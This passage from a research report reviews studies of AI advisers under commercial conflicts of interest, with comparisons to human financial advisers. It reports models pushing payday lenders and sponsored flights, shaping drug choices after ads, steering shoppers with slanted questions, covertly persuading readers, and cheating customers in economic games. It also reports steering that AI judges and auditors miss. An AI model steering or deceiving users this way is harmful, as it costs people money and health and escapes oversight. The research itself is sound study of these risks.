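The third set of tests involved services that the user did not need or that could do harm. When a user asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsored study service in 47 per cent of responses, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 per cent and Claude in 25 per cent. GPT-5.1 never mentioned it. In another test, the user described serious money troubles and the system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors. These companies offer short, expensive loans that can trap borrowers in debt. Claude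 recommended them in at most 1 per cent of cases, while every other model did so in more than 60 per cent.

The models' behaviour is harder to defend in the loan experiment than in the flight experiment, where one could say they did what the website had asked, like a shop assistant who suggests the shop's own brand. The loan prompt asked the model to promote the sponsors only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have followed its instructions fully without mentioning a payday lender, and Claude's result shows that refusing was possible.

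Operators can also use the system prompt to protect users. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more, often in over 90 per cent of trials. An operator that adds a line about putting the customer first would therefore need to check that it works.

### How far the flight results can be trusted

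The system prompt encouraged sponsored options, so the percentages measure how readily models comply with that encouragement, not how often they favour sponsors without it. Wu and colleagues used price as their main measure of what was good for the user, although a real traveller might pay more for a better departure time. They tested models without the search tools and memory that commercial assistants have. They also steered the models only through prompts, although a company could do so through training. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

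Maier and colleagues' replication eases some of these doubts. They ran the tests on ten openly downloadable models, including some released in 2026, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the more expensive flight in 47 per cent of trials on average, with a range from 17 to 81 per cent. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The loan figures come from a keyword search, so they include a few replies that named a lender only to warn against it.

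GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of trials, well below the rate that Wu and colleagues' results imply. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI probably changed the model behind the name. Small technical choices also had a large effect on the results. Like Wu and colleagues, Maier's team used another AI model to classify the answers. In their first attempt, that model often ran out of space before giving a classification, which produced a sponsored rate of 4.7 per cent instead of the roughly 65 per cent they expected from the original results. The broad finding held up when a second team tested different models, but the exact percentage for any one model is less certain.

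In the replication, the user could also undo most of this steering by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations then fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open models and from 53 per cent to zero in the two OpenAI models. The models already had both prices, however, and a table would help much less if the operator had kept the cheaper flight out of the search results.

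### Showing a model a drug advertisement

An operator may be able to steer a model's advice without instructing it. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to choose treatments for patients described in the prompt. In some trials, a clearly labelled advertisement immediately before the case described a real drug but did not tell the model to recommend it. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that the study comprised four experiments, 33 scenarios and 258,559 queries. When the models had to pick one of four named drugs, advertising a drug raised the rate at which they chose it from 35.0 to 47.6 per cent.

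The effect varied widely by developer. In an earlier version of the study, the advertisement raised selection of the advertised drug by 29.8 percentage points in Google's models, 10.9 points in OpenAI's and about 2 points in Anthropic's, according to Inc. Russia. In four combinations of model and scenario, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

The advertisements changed recommendations where several treatments were medically reasonable, but did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or of a drug that was a worse choice for the patient. This makes their influence hard to see, because a doctor who checked the answer would find an acceptable drug. In written answers, models repeated 52.7 per cent of the advertisement's claims when they chose the advertised drug and 19.4 per cent when they did not, and only 29.9 per cent of the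 answers mentioned the advertisement. Patients could still be worse off if the promoted drug costs more than an equally good one, but as ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* notes, the researchers did not measure the effect on prescriptions, spending or health.

OpenAI says that it runs ads separately from the chat model, so ChatGPT does not currently work like this experiment. Omar and colleagues' results show why that separation matters, because a model may change its advice just from reading an advertisement. The results may also apply to outside sellers, although the researchers did not test this. If a search tool retrieves a drug company's promotional page, the model reads similar claims without even a label.

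OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, relies on advertising to offer free access, according to a journal article quoted in EBSCO's *are physicians easy prey*. That alone is not evidence that the ads are part of the model's input or that they affect its answers.

### Steering through questions

An assistant can also mislead a shopper by asking the wrong question. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), a simulated shopper chooses between two pairs of headphones. Li scores each pair out of 10 on comfort, battery life and a third feature, which could be sound quality.

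| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 103 | 114 |

Suppose B is the sponsored product and the shopper's decision depends 68 per cent on sound, 22 per cent on comfort and 10 per cent on battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends B. On Li's scale, which adds up the weighted scores and subtracts a little for a higher price, B is worth 0.53 to this shopper and A is worth 0.76. Everything the assistant said was true and its recommendation fits the shopper's answer, but it never asked about sound.

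Li tested whether a model would do this. One copy of a recent OpenAI model wrote the question, and another made the recommendation without knowing which product was sponsored. With a neutral instruction, the shopper got the sponsored product in 40 per cent of the 40 test cases. When Li told the first copy to remain helpful but mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product, no choice changed. When Li explicitly told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70 per cent. The shopper ended up worse off than with a neutral question in 12 cases and better off in none.

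Two differences may explain why the mild instruction failed here when a similar one worked in the flight experiment. Li used a newer model, and the recommending model knew nothing about the sponsor, so the instruction could affect the outcome only through the wording of one question. The study is also small, with 40 cases drawn from 20 situations that follow the same template and use preferences Li invented, so it could have missed a modest effect. It still shows that an operator could steer the result while keeping all commercial information from the recommending model.

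An auditor could easily miss such steering. Li had an AI judge examine 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best choice. When Li had the judge assess the questions separately, it did notice that they were one-sided. Li also cites a 2025 proposal for auctioning sponsored questions, so at least some researchers are already interested in using this method commercially.

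### What deployed assistants recommend

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the prompts or advertisements themselves, so the results show what an operator could make a model do. To find out what commercial products do, researchers have to query the products themselves, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did in September 2026.

The researchers took 117 shopping questions that real users had typed into chatbots and submitted each one three times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. They used the public websites from the Netherlands without logging in. They also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, which software developers use to access the models. They collected 1,536 responses in total. AI Overviews contributed the fewest because only 134 of 351 searches produced a usable summary.

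The assistants differed in how they presented their advice. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79 per cent of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for AI Overviews. It called some product "best" in 73 per cent of these answers, compared with 43 and 48 per cent for the other two. All three also asked the user a question in 82 to 97 per cent of answers, so an operator would have opportunities in ordinary use to steer users through selective questions.

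These differences may reflect only a choice of tone, and a confident recommendation is not evidence that anyone paid for it. The sources varied even more than the tone. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4 per cent of the websites they displayed, and in about three-quarters of comparisons they shared none. Commercial agreements, different search technology or chance could explain this, and an outsider who sees only the list of websites cannot tell which.

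The audit also casts doubt on how well tests through an API represent what consumers see. When the researchers sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, the two shared only 12 per cent of their displayed websites on average, compared with 14.8 per cent for Gemini. The researchers could not confirm that ChatGPT's website and API used the same model. An operator could pass a test of its API while its consumer product gave quite different advice.

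Even on the public website, an auditor can learn little from one or two answers, because the assistants often contradict themselves. For 27 to 40 per cent of questions, an assistant called a product "best" in some of three repetitions but not in others. Suppose an operator's steering raised the selection of one product from 35.0 to 47.6 per cent, as the drug advertisements did. By a standard statistical calculation, an auditor would need about 235 answers with the steering and 235 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Omar and colleagues could collect both sets because they controlled the advertisement, but only the operator of a commercial assistant can switch its steering off.

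## Do people follow AI advice, and do they notice when it is steered?

A slanted answer does the household no harm if the household ignores the advice or notices the slant. Chat logs don't show what people did afterwards, so researchers have to find that out separately to learn whether people follow advice. Testing whether people notice steering means steering them without telling them. Several teams have now done one or the other, although none has tried to steer people in a decision as large as a mortgage.

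### Acting on personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said yes, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

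The control group's figure is high partly because GPT-4o gave that group tips too, about hobbies. It is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since some people may have done what they already planned to do, and others may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Both would also inflate the 75.6 per cent, so the gap of 16 points is the more reliable result. But that gap compares advice on a personal problem with tips about a hobby, and the trial had no group that talked to a friend about the same problem, or to no one.

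The researchers also randomly varied whether GPT-4o received personal details about the participant. With those details, 77.7 per cent of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent without them. The margin of error for this 4.1-point difference runs from almost nothing to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in everyday use, because GPT-4o had only some survey answers, whereas an assistant with a memory can draw on hundreds of conversations.

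Participants did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. The team used AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and people followed high-stakes advice in more than 60 per cent of cases. Those who called their problem very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62 per cent of them still did. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial is weaker evidence about decisions that could ruin someone.

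Talking through a problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. The advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of tips about hobbies. The researchers judged 0.09 per cent of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone. People followed the advice readily even though it did them no measurable good, which suggests that a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that the advice is good.

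The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and gave each person a single session, so it can't show whether people who consult an assistant every day learn when to distrust it or stop questioning it.

### From a recommendation to the shop

Browsing records avoid the problem of self-report. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, used a panel of volunteers in two English-speaking countries who let a company record the web pages they visited and their conversations with five AI assistants. The researchers looked for answers that named a specific product at one of twenty large retailers, then checked whether the person went to look at it. They focused on people who had not visited that retailer in the previous week and had not mentioned it themselves.

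Within a day, 2.07 per cent of these answers led to a visit to the named product's page, compared with a rate of 0.02 per cent for the same people in earlier weeks. On days when shoppers opened any product page at the named shop, 44 per cent looked at a product from their own answer. When the researchers checked the same visits against a similar answer that someone else had received, only 1.5 per cent matched.

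The 2 per cent here and the 75 per cent in the British trial measure different things. The trial counted people who said they had acted on advice at some point over several weeks. Iannelli and Ai counted visits to one page at one shop within 24 hours, so they missed anyone who bought elsewhere or visited later. Most shopping answers lead to no immediate visit, but when people go to the shop, the assistant strongly influences what they look at.

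Some of these shoppers may have wanted the product before they asked. Iannelli and Ai found that shoppers had mentioned only 8 per cent of the matched products in their own messages, and that visits did not rise at times when the same people were equally busy online but had received no such answer. These findings make prior intent a less likely explanation but do not rule it out. The data cover visits, not purchases. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI and withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

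After an AI assistant recommended a product or shop, 89 per cent of visits to the shop showed no sign of having come from the assistant, and more than half followed a web search. A shop could therefore seldom tell from its own records that an AI adviser had sent the customer. Shoppers viewed two or more products in 31.4 per cent of these visits, compared with 26.2 per cent of their other visits. Looking around gives them some chance of finding something better, which they lose if they let an agent do the buying.

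### Steering people towards sponsored e-books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested steering in two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. The researchers preregistered both experiments, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the price instead, but participants did not know this when choosing. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

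Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

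| Version | How it treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first, but described every book in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with labels | Did the same, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
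| Covert chat | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversational format made little difference by itself. People using the neutral chat chose sponsored books slightly more often than they would have at random, but not significantly more often than people using search. The chat showed them several books side by side with comparable descriptions, so they had little reason to prefer the one listed first.

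The persuasive chatbot did not give readers that fair comparison. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it in superlatives and tied it to what the reader had said they liked. It described the other books flatly and added caveats about them. It rarely told outright falsehoods. Salvi and colleagues found that the caveats and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than anything the chatbot said in that book's favour. The models chose when to use each technique, so these associations may not be causal. They are consistent with the headphones example in the previous section, where the assistant steered the shopper by never mentioning sound quality.

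All five models were about equally persuasive. Claude was among the models least likely to favour the sponsored flight in Wu and colleagues' tests, but the prompt there only encouraged it to do so. In this study the instruction was explicit, and using Claude gave readers no clear protection.

Most people did not notice the steering. Only 22.3 per cent of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although about 80 per cent of the books this group named were indeed sponsored. The covert chatbot led to a third fewer sponsored choices than the persuasive one, but only 14.6 per cent of its users reported bias.

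### Why the labels barely helped

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the true reduction could also be as large as 12 points, but even then nearly half of participants would choose a sponsored book. The comparison is also weaker because the unlabelled version ran in January and the labelled one in February, with separate groups of recruits.

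Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with what the chatbot was telling them. The techniques described above support this explanation, because a label on the sponsored book does not flag the lukewarm description of its unlabelled rival. The models also persuaded just as hard when the labels were on, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

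People may not even see a label. Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a general-purpose chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and asked them to use it for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a meal plan, a story or a cover letter. One group saw no ads, one saw unlabelled ads, and one saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. The ads could be intrusive. In one teacher's cover letter, the chatbot inserted a sentence about how the applicant used Canva, a design tool.

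Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and at most four people clicked on it. Many more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. Asking was not always reliable, since one participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

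Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads, and some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. The ratings fell when the ads were labeled. These differences are uncertain because each version had only about 30 users. The low rate at which participants recognized the ads is more striking, because the chatbot put an ad into every answer where one was remotely relevant. A commercial product could advertise much less often, which could make its ads harder to notice.

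People who trust an AI less may still be influenced by it just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot had instructions to take their side. A banner saying it was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less and see it as less objective. But they came away about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. The study could have missed a small benefit. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a sales pitch, because the user wants it to be true.

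Disclosure had its best result in a political experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which a chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults. Their views moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added little information, since nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, and their views moved by 6.3 points.

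The e-book readers had received a warning too, so it may matter how much a disclosure reveals. The instructions describe the method and the attempt to conceal it, while a warning that some products will be promoted leaves readers to work out how. This explanation is tentative, because opinions on policy are quite different from choices of novels. Showing users the instructions would also be an unreliable remedy, because an operator that wants to steer users in secret will not disclose them.

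### Did the steering harm anyone?

After choosing a book, participants in Salvi and colleagues' study could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book in each of the five versions, and the differences between versions could be chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. Most people who had kept their book kept it again. The share who did so fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions and by 3.2 points after neutral chat. It fell by 1.2 points with search, which could also be chance.

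Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. A defender of AI shopping could use the same numbers to argue that nobody lost anything. They could point out that good booksellers also persuade customers to buy books, and that chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, though no more confident that the book would suit them. Li, reviewing the experiment, claims only that persuasion did not significantly reduce the share who kept the book.

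The dollar test is too weak to decide between these views. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most of them cared little about any book. Sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest, and readers who gave in to the chatbot did not end up with a predictably worse book. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, by contrast, a user who gave in would have lost hundreds of dollars.

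It is unknown whether persuasion would work as well with that much money at stake. People may compare more carefully when a mistake is expensive, but participants in the British trial were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as any other.

### Would users punish a disloyal adviser?

Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports an Ipsos survey in which 63 per cent of 1,085 American adults agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less. But people can act on that attitude only when they recognise an ad, and the experiments suggest that they often don't.

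Users' suspicions are also a poor guide to whether a chatbot is steering them. Judging from the detection figures, about 10 per cent of people who used the neutral chatbot reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. Among people whose chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books, 14.6 per cent reported bias. If everyone who suspected bias left, an operator would keep only about five more users in every hundred by describing books neutrally. These figures may be too high for everyday use, because the researchers asked each person directly about bias a few minutes after the conversation. But a regular user has many more chances to spot a pattern than someone in a single session.

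Steering can lose an operator money even when few users notice it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sponsored sale earns the operator $20 and a user who leaves costs it $60. Among 100 users, the openly persuasive chatbot would produce about 41 more sponsored choices than chance, worth $820 if all of them became sales. About 22 users would notice bias, and if they all left, the operator would lose $1,320. The steering would pay only if fewer than about six in ten of them left, and none of these experiments measured how many would. If each user were worth less than about $37, as may well be true of free users, the operator would profit even if all 22 left.

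People reacted more strongly when someone told them what had happened. The e-book readers rated their choices lower only after the researchers had explained the steering, and some of the Michigan participants felt angry and tricked once they saw the disclosure. Public exposure is therefore a greater risk to an operator than users noticing the steering themselves.

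## Are AI advisers more conflicted than the human advisers they replace?

Whether an AI adviser leaves a household worse off depends on what it replaces, which may not be impartial advice. A household that doesn't ask ChatGPT where to put its $100,000 of savings may instead talk to a salesperson who earns a commission, click on a paid search result, or decide alone.

A chatbot is riskier than a search page mainly when its operator tells it to sell, as the e-book experiment showed. Even a biased adviser can be better than no adviser. In the earlier savings example, the operator's slightly biased advice cut the household's average error by more than half, although a large enough bias would have made the advice worthless.

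### What human advisers recommend

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors pose as clients and take different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios chased funds that had recently done well, a mistake that can benefit advisers by leading clients into more expensive funds. Others held a lot of stock in the client's employer, or were already well diversified in index funds, which track a whole market at low cost.

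The advisers encouraged clients who chased returns, but urged even those with good, cheap index-fund portfolios to move into actively managed funds, which charge higher fees for trying to beat the market. If they had simply wanted to please their clients, they would have approved of the index funds just as readily.

Schoar (2015) later reported figures from the audit, in which professional mystery shoppers made more than 250 visits in the Boston area and asked about investing their retirement savings. Advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5 per cent of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50 per cent. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those who were only brokers.

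The study covered one American city more than a decade ago, and some of the advisers may have sincerely believed in active management, though their clients would have paid the same high fees either way. Schoar also notes that requiring advisers in Germany to explain how they were paid had no noticeable effect, much like the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment.

Pushing an expensive fund is usually legal. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) provides the best evidence on advisers who broke the rules, using public records on about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts only six of the regulator's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7 per cent of advisers had such a record. The share ranged from one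 in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors to more than one in seven at Oppenheimer & Co. and two other firms.

Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Anyone could have looked up their records, so this counts against the view that reputation keeps advisers honest. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents.

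Settlements with customers cost the industry almost $500 million a year. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from ideas42, which helped to set up the mystery-shopper study, repeats an academic estimate that conflicted investment advice costs Americans $17 billion a year. The two figures measure different things, but the second is more than thirty times the first. Most of the harm from biased advice may therefore come from recommendations that break no rule, and an AI adviser could do the same kind of harm without its operator breaking any law.

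### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists call services like these credence goods, meaning that the buyer may never learn how good they were. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with goods whose quality buyers can discover. Drivers know what petrol is, shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and people find out what a wine is like by drinking it. By contrast, a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new gearbox, and an investor who has a good year can't tell whether the advice was good or the market was rising.

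Researchers study this problem with a game in which four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the experts can tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The experts post a price for each treatment, and a customer who chooses an expert must accept the expert's decision and pay. A customer who chooses no expert keeps 1.6.

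An expert can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving more than the customer needs, or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. If nothing prevents it, a purely selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, p. Half the customers then have their problem solved, so a customer can expect to gain

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

Customers do better by visiting the expert than by staying away only if p is below 3.4. Honest treatment would create an average gain of 6 per customer (the 10 from solving the problem minus an average cost of 4), for a total of 24 across the market. If every customer gets the cheap treatment, the total falls to 12.

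### Language models in the expert's role

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the customers. They simulated 50 markets for each of four instructions to the experts. The table shows the results when the players met only once and no rule restrained the experts.

| Instruction to the expert | Average prices, cheap / expensive | Cheating | Customers who came |
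|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 5 / 8 | Always | None |
| Maximise your own payoff | 5 / 7 | Always | None |
| Care only about fairness | 4 / 8 | Little, mostly unneeded expensive treatment | None |
| Maximise the total payoff | 2 / 6 | Almost none | Nearly all |

When given no goal, GPT-5.1 planned to cheat every customer, as it did when told to be selfish. The customers couldn't see the experts' instructions, so it was sensible for them to stay away. At a price of 8, a customer who assumed they would be cheated would expect to lose 3 on average.

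Erlei and Meub then let the same players meet for 16 rounds. Prices fell and nearly all the customers took part, but experts with a selfish goal or no stated goal kept cheating. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had no consistent effect. It raised the customers' total income from $103 to $184 when experts had no stated goal, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when experts were selfish, less than the $102 those customers would have made by not taking part. Customers paid attention to prices and largely ignored what the expert stood to gain, which is a reason to be cautious about letting one's own AI agent bargain with a seller's.

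GPT-5.1 may have been playing to win, because the prompt called the two sides Player A and Player B and instructed the model to find a strategy for the game. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT would cheat a household. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, came closer to real advice by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet serve human customers and telling it that its choices would affect what real people earned. The AI experts made more money than human experts, at the customers' expense. Markets with only humans generally created more value, partly because many human experts were more honest than purely self-interested people would be.

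Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the result points to a difference that the comparison with brokers can miss. Human advisers who earn commissions also have a conscience, while an AI adviser's operator has to supply the equivalent of one through training or instructions.

In another part of the study, human experts could let an AI play for them and choose its goal. A large share told it to maximise the total payoff rather than the expert's own. When customers could see these goals, they chose such experts in large numbers, and the market did better than one with humans alone. The gain disappeared when the goals were hidden. An honest AI adviser may therefore need a way to prove its honesty, which a company's own assurance does not provide.

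### Who gains from cheaper advice

The clearest advantage of automated advice is its lower cost. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which adjust the mix of investments as the owner ages. A household with $100,000 earning 5 per cent a year before costs would have about $164,000 after 20 years at the higher cost and $219,000 at the lower one. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription would cost $4,800 over the same period, so a chatbot that only persuaded the household to buy the cheaper fund would save it many times the price of the subscription.

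The Canadian clients didn't get much tailored advice for their money either. The adviser's own preferences explained more of the differences between portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or investment horizon. But human advisers can also help with retirement, tax and inheritance, and the fee comparison doesn't account for what that help is worth.

People who get no professional advice have the most to gain. Egan and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 per cent of American households had sought advice from a financial professional as of 2010. Some of the other 44 per cent wouldn't have needed it, but others probably had too little money to interest an adviser. Robo-advisers, which ask clients about their goals and then manage a portfolio automatically, already serve some of these people at lower cost.

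Robo-advisers also show that automation doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Many charge a percentage of the client's assets instead of a commission on each sale, which removes the incentive to recommend constant trading. But Feng and colleagues point out that robo-advisers often favour their own company's funds, and that some may profit from where they send a client's trades. An adviser that earns a percentage of assets would also have a reason to want the household to invest its savings rather than pay off its mortgage.

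Robo-advisers mostly advise on investments, whereas a general-purpose chatbot will also discuss mortgages and job offers. Covering more topics helps people only if the advice is good, and the British trial gave reason to doubt that people's willingness to follow advice shows that it is good.

### Is ChatGPT a poor salesperson?

A more favourable sign for AI advisers is that they don't usually behave like salespeople unless someone tells them to. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, examined a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 and picked out 279 in which the user seemed to be asking what to buy. The first reply contained recommending language in 63 of them. None contained a phrase for closing a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter search for users who plainly wanted to buy something left 56 conversations, again with no such phrase.

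Newer models gave similar results. Tannenbaum checked GPT-5.4's replies to 383 shopping prompts that his company uses to track how brands appear in AI answers. None of the replies used closing language when the prompt asked for a recommendation, but about 10 per cent did when it contained a word such as "buy" or "book".

But a search for set phrases can't measure how well a model sells. A chatbot can sell a product by calling it "my pick", as ChatGPT often did in the Dutch audit, without mentioning a cart. The e-book experiment also showed that leading models can be very persuasive when an operator asks them to be. Tannenbaum's evidence is better read as describing what these models do by default, and he acknowledges that it doesn't show they can't sell.

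He also ran a small test of how a model's advice changes with its instructions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, advised imaginary buyers in five situations, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a concrete next step, such as starting a trial, in all five situations, while the assistant did so in two. Each version clearly chose the right product in only three.

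In one case, a buyer looking for an office said the business might outgrow it after six months. The assistant wavered between a six-month term and a 24-month contract with a lower monthly price, while the sales version recommended the 24-month contract. Both versions also made a mistake unrelated to selling: they first recommended a six-seat venue for seven people, then corrected themselves later in the response. Five cases with one small model are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, but they show that an adviser without a conflict can still be wrong.

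Tannenbaum reports a separate field trial on 100 websites, in which a sales agent called Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, converted 21.6 per cent more of the visitors who engaged with it than a leading general-purpose model with the same tools did. His company ran the trial and has commercial ties to Javo, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If the result holds up, shops will have good reason to replace neutral assistants with agents trained to sell, and an operator that wanted commissions could train its adviser the same way.

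### One system in place of many advisers

A subscription chatbot with no sponsor probably has less reason to mislead a household than a broker who earns a commission. It has no such advantage over a human adviser who charges a flat fee and has a duty of loyalty. If the chatbot's operator takes commissions, the chatbot differs from the broker mainly in how many people it advises.

More than 650,000 registered financial advisers worked in the United States when Egan and colleagues wrote, while ChatGPT alone has over 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 7 per cent of human advisers cost each of their clients $1,000 a year and the rest cost their clients nothing, so the average loss is $70 per client. An AI adviser that cost every user $70 a year would cause the same average loss, but few users would notice and hardly any would sue. In the American records, the median settlement for misconduct was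 $40,000, which is enough to make a complaint worthwhile. A slight bias in a popular AI adviser could therefore cost people more in total than a scandal at a brokerage, while causing much less trouble for the company responsible.

An AI adviser is easy to change, for better or worse. A dishonest human adviser who is fired may take his habits to a competitor, whereas an AI operator can correct a fault for every user at once. In the credence-goods game, a single sentence about fairness removed most of GPT-5.1's cheating. But an operator can add a harmful sentence just as quickly, without persuading thousands of employees to cooperate. Well-meant instructions can also backfire, as when telling the same model to serve only the customer made it favour sponsored flights more often.

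AI advisers have a clearer advantage in how easily they can be tested. The study of human advisers needed professional mystery shoppers and more than 250 appointments, and an adviser who met the same client twice would probably remember the first visit. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations, changing only the client's age or savings, at very little cost. The operator can do this before releasing a new version, which no brokerage can do with a new employee. Outside auditors still face the difficulties described earlier, including the fact that consumer products answer differently from the versions offered to software developers.

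Human advisers are easier to hold responsible, at least on paper. An American broker has a name, an employer and a public disciplinary record, and clients who win a dispute can receive compensation. When a chatbot recommends a bad mortgage, the household may have to work out whether to blame the developer, the company that deployed the model or the lender. A later section covers the law on this. The credence-goods experiments suggest that holding advisers responsible matters a great deal. When Erlei and Meub required the experts to solve every customer's problem, all the customers came to them, whatever goal the experts had. Selfish experts still overcharged, but could no longer take the money and leave the problem unsolved.

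## Does reliance weaken the ability to check the advice?

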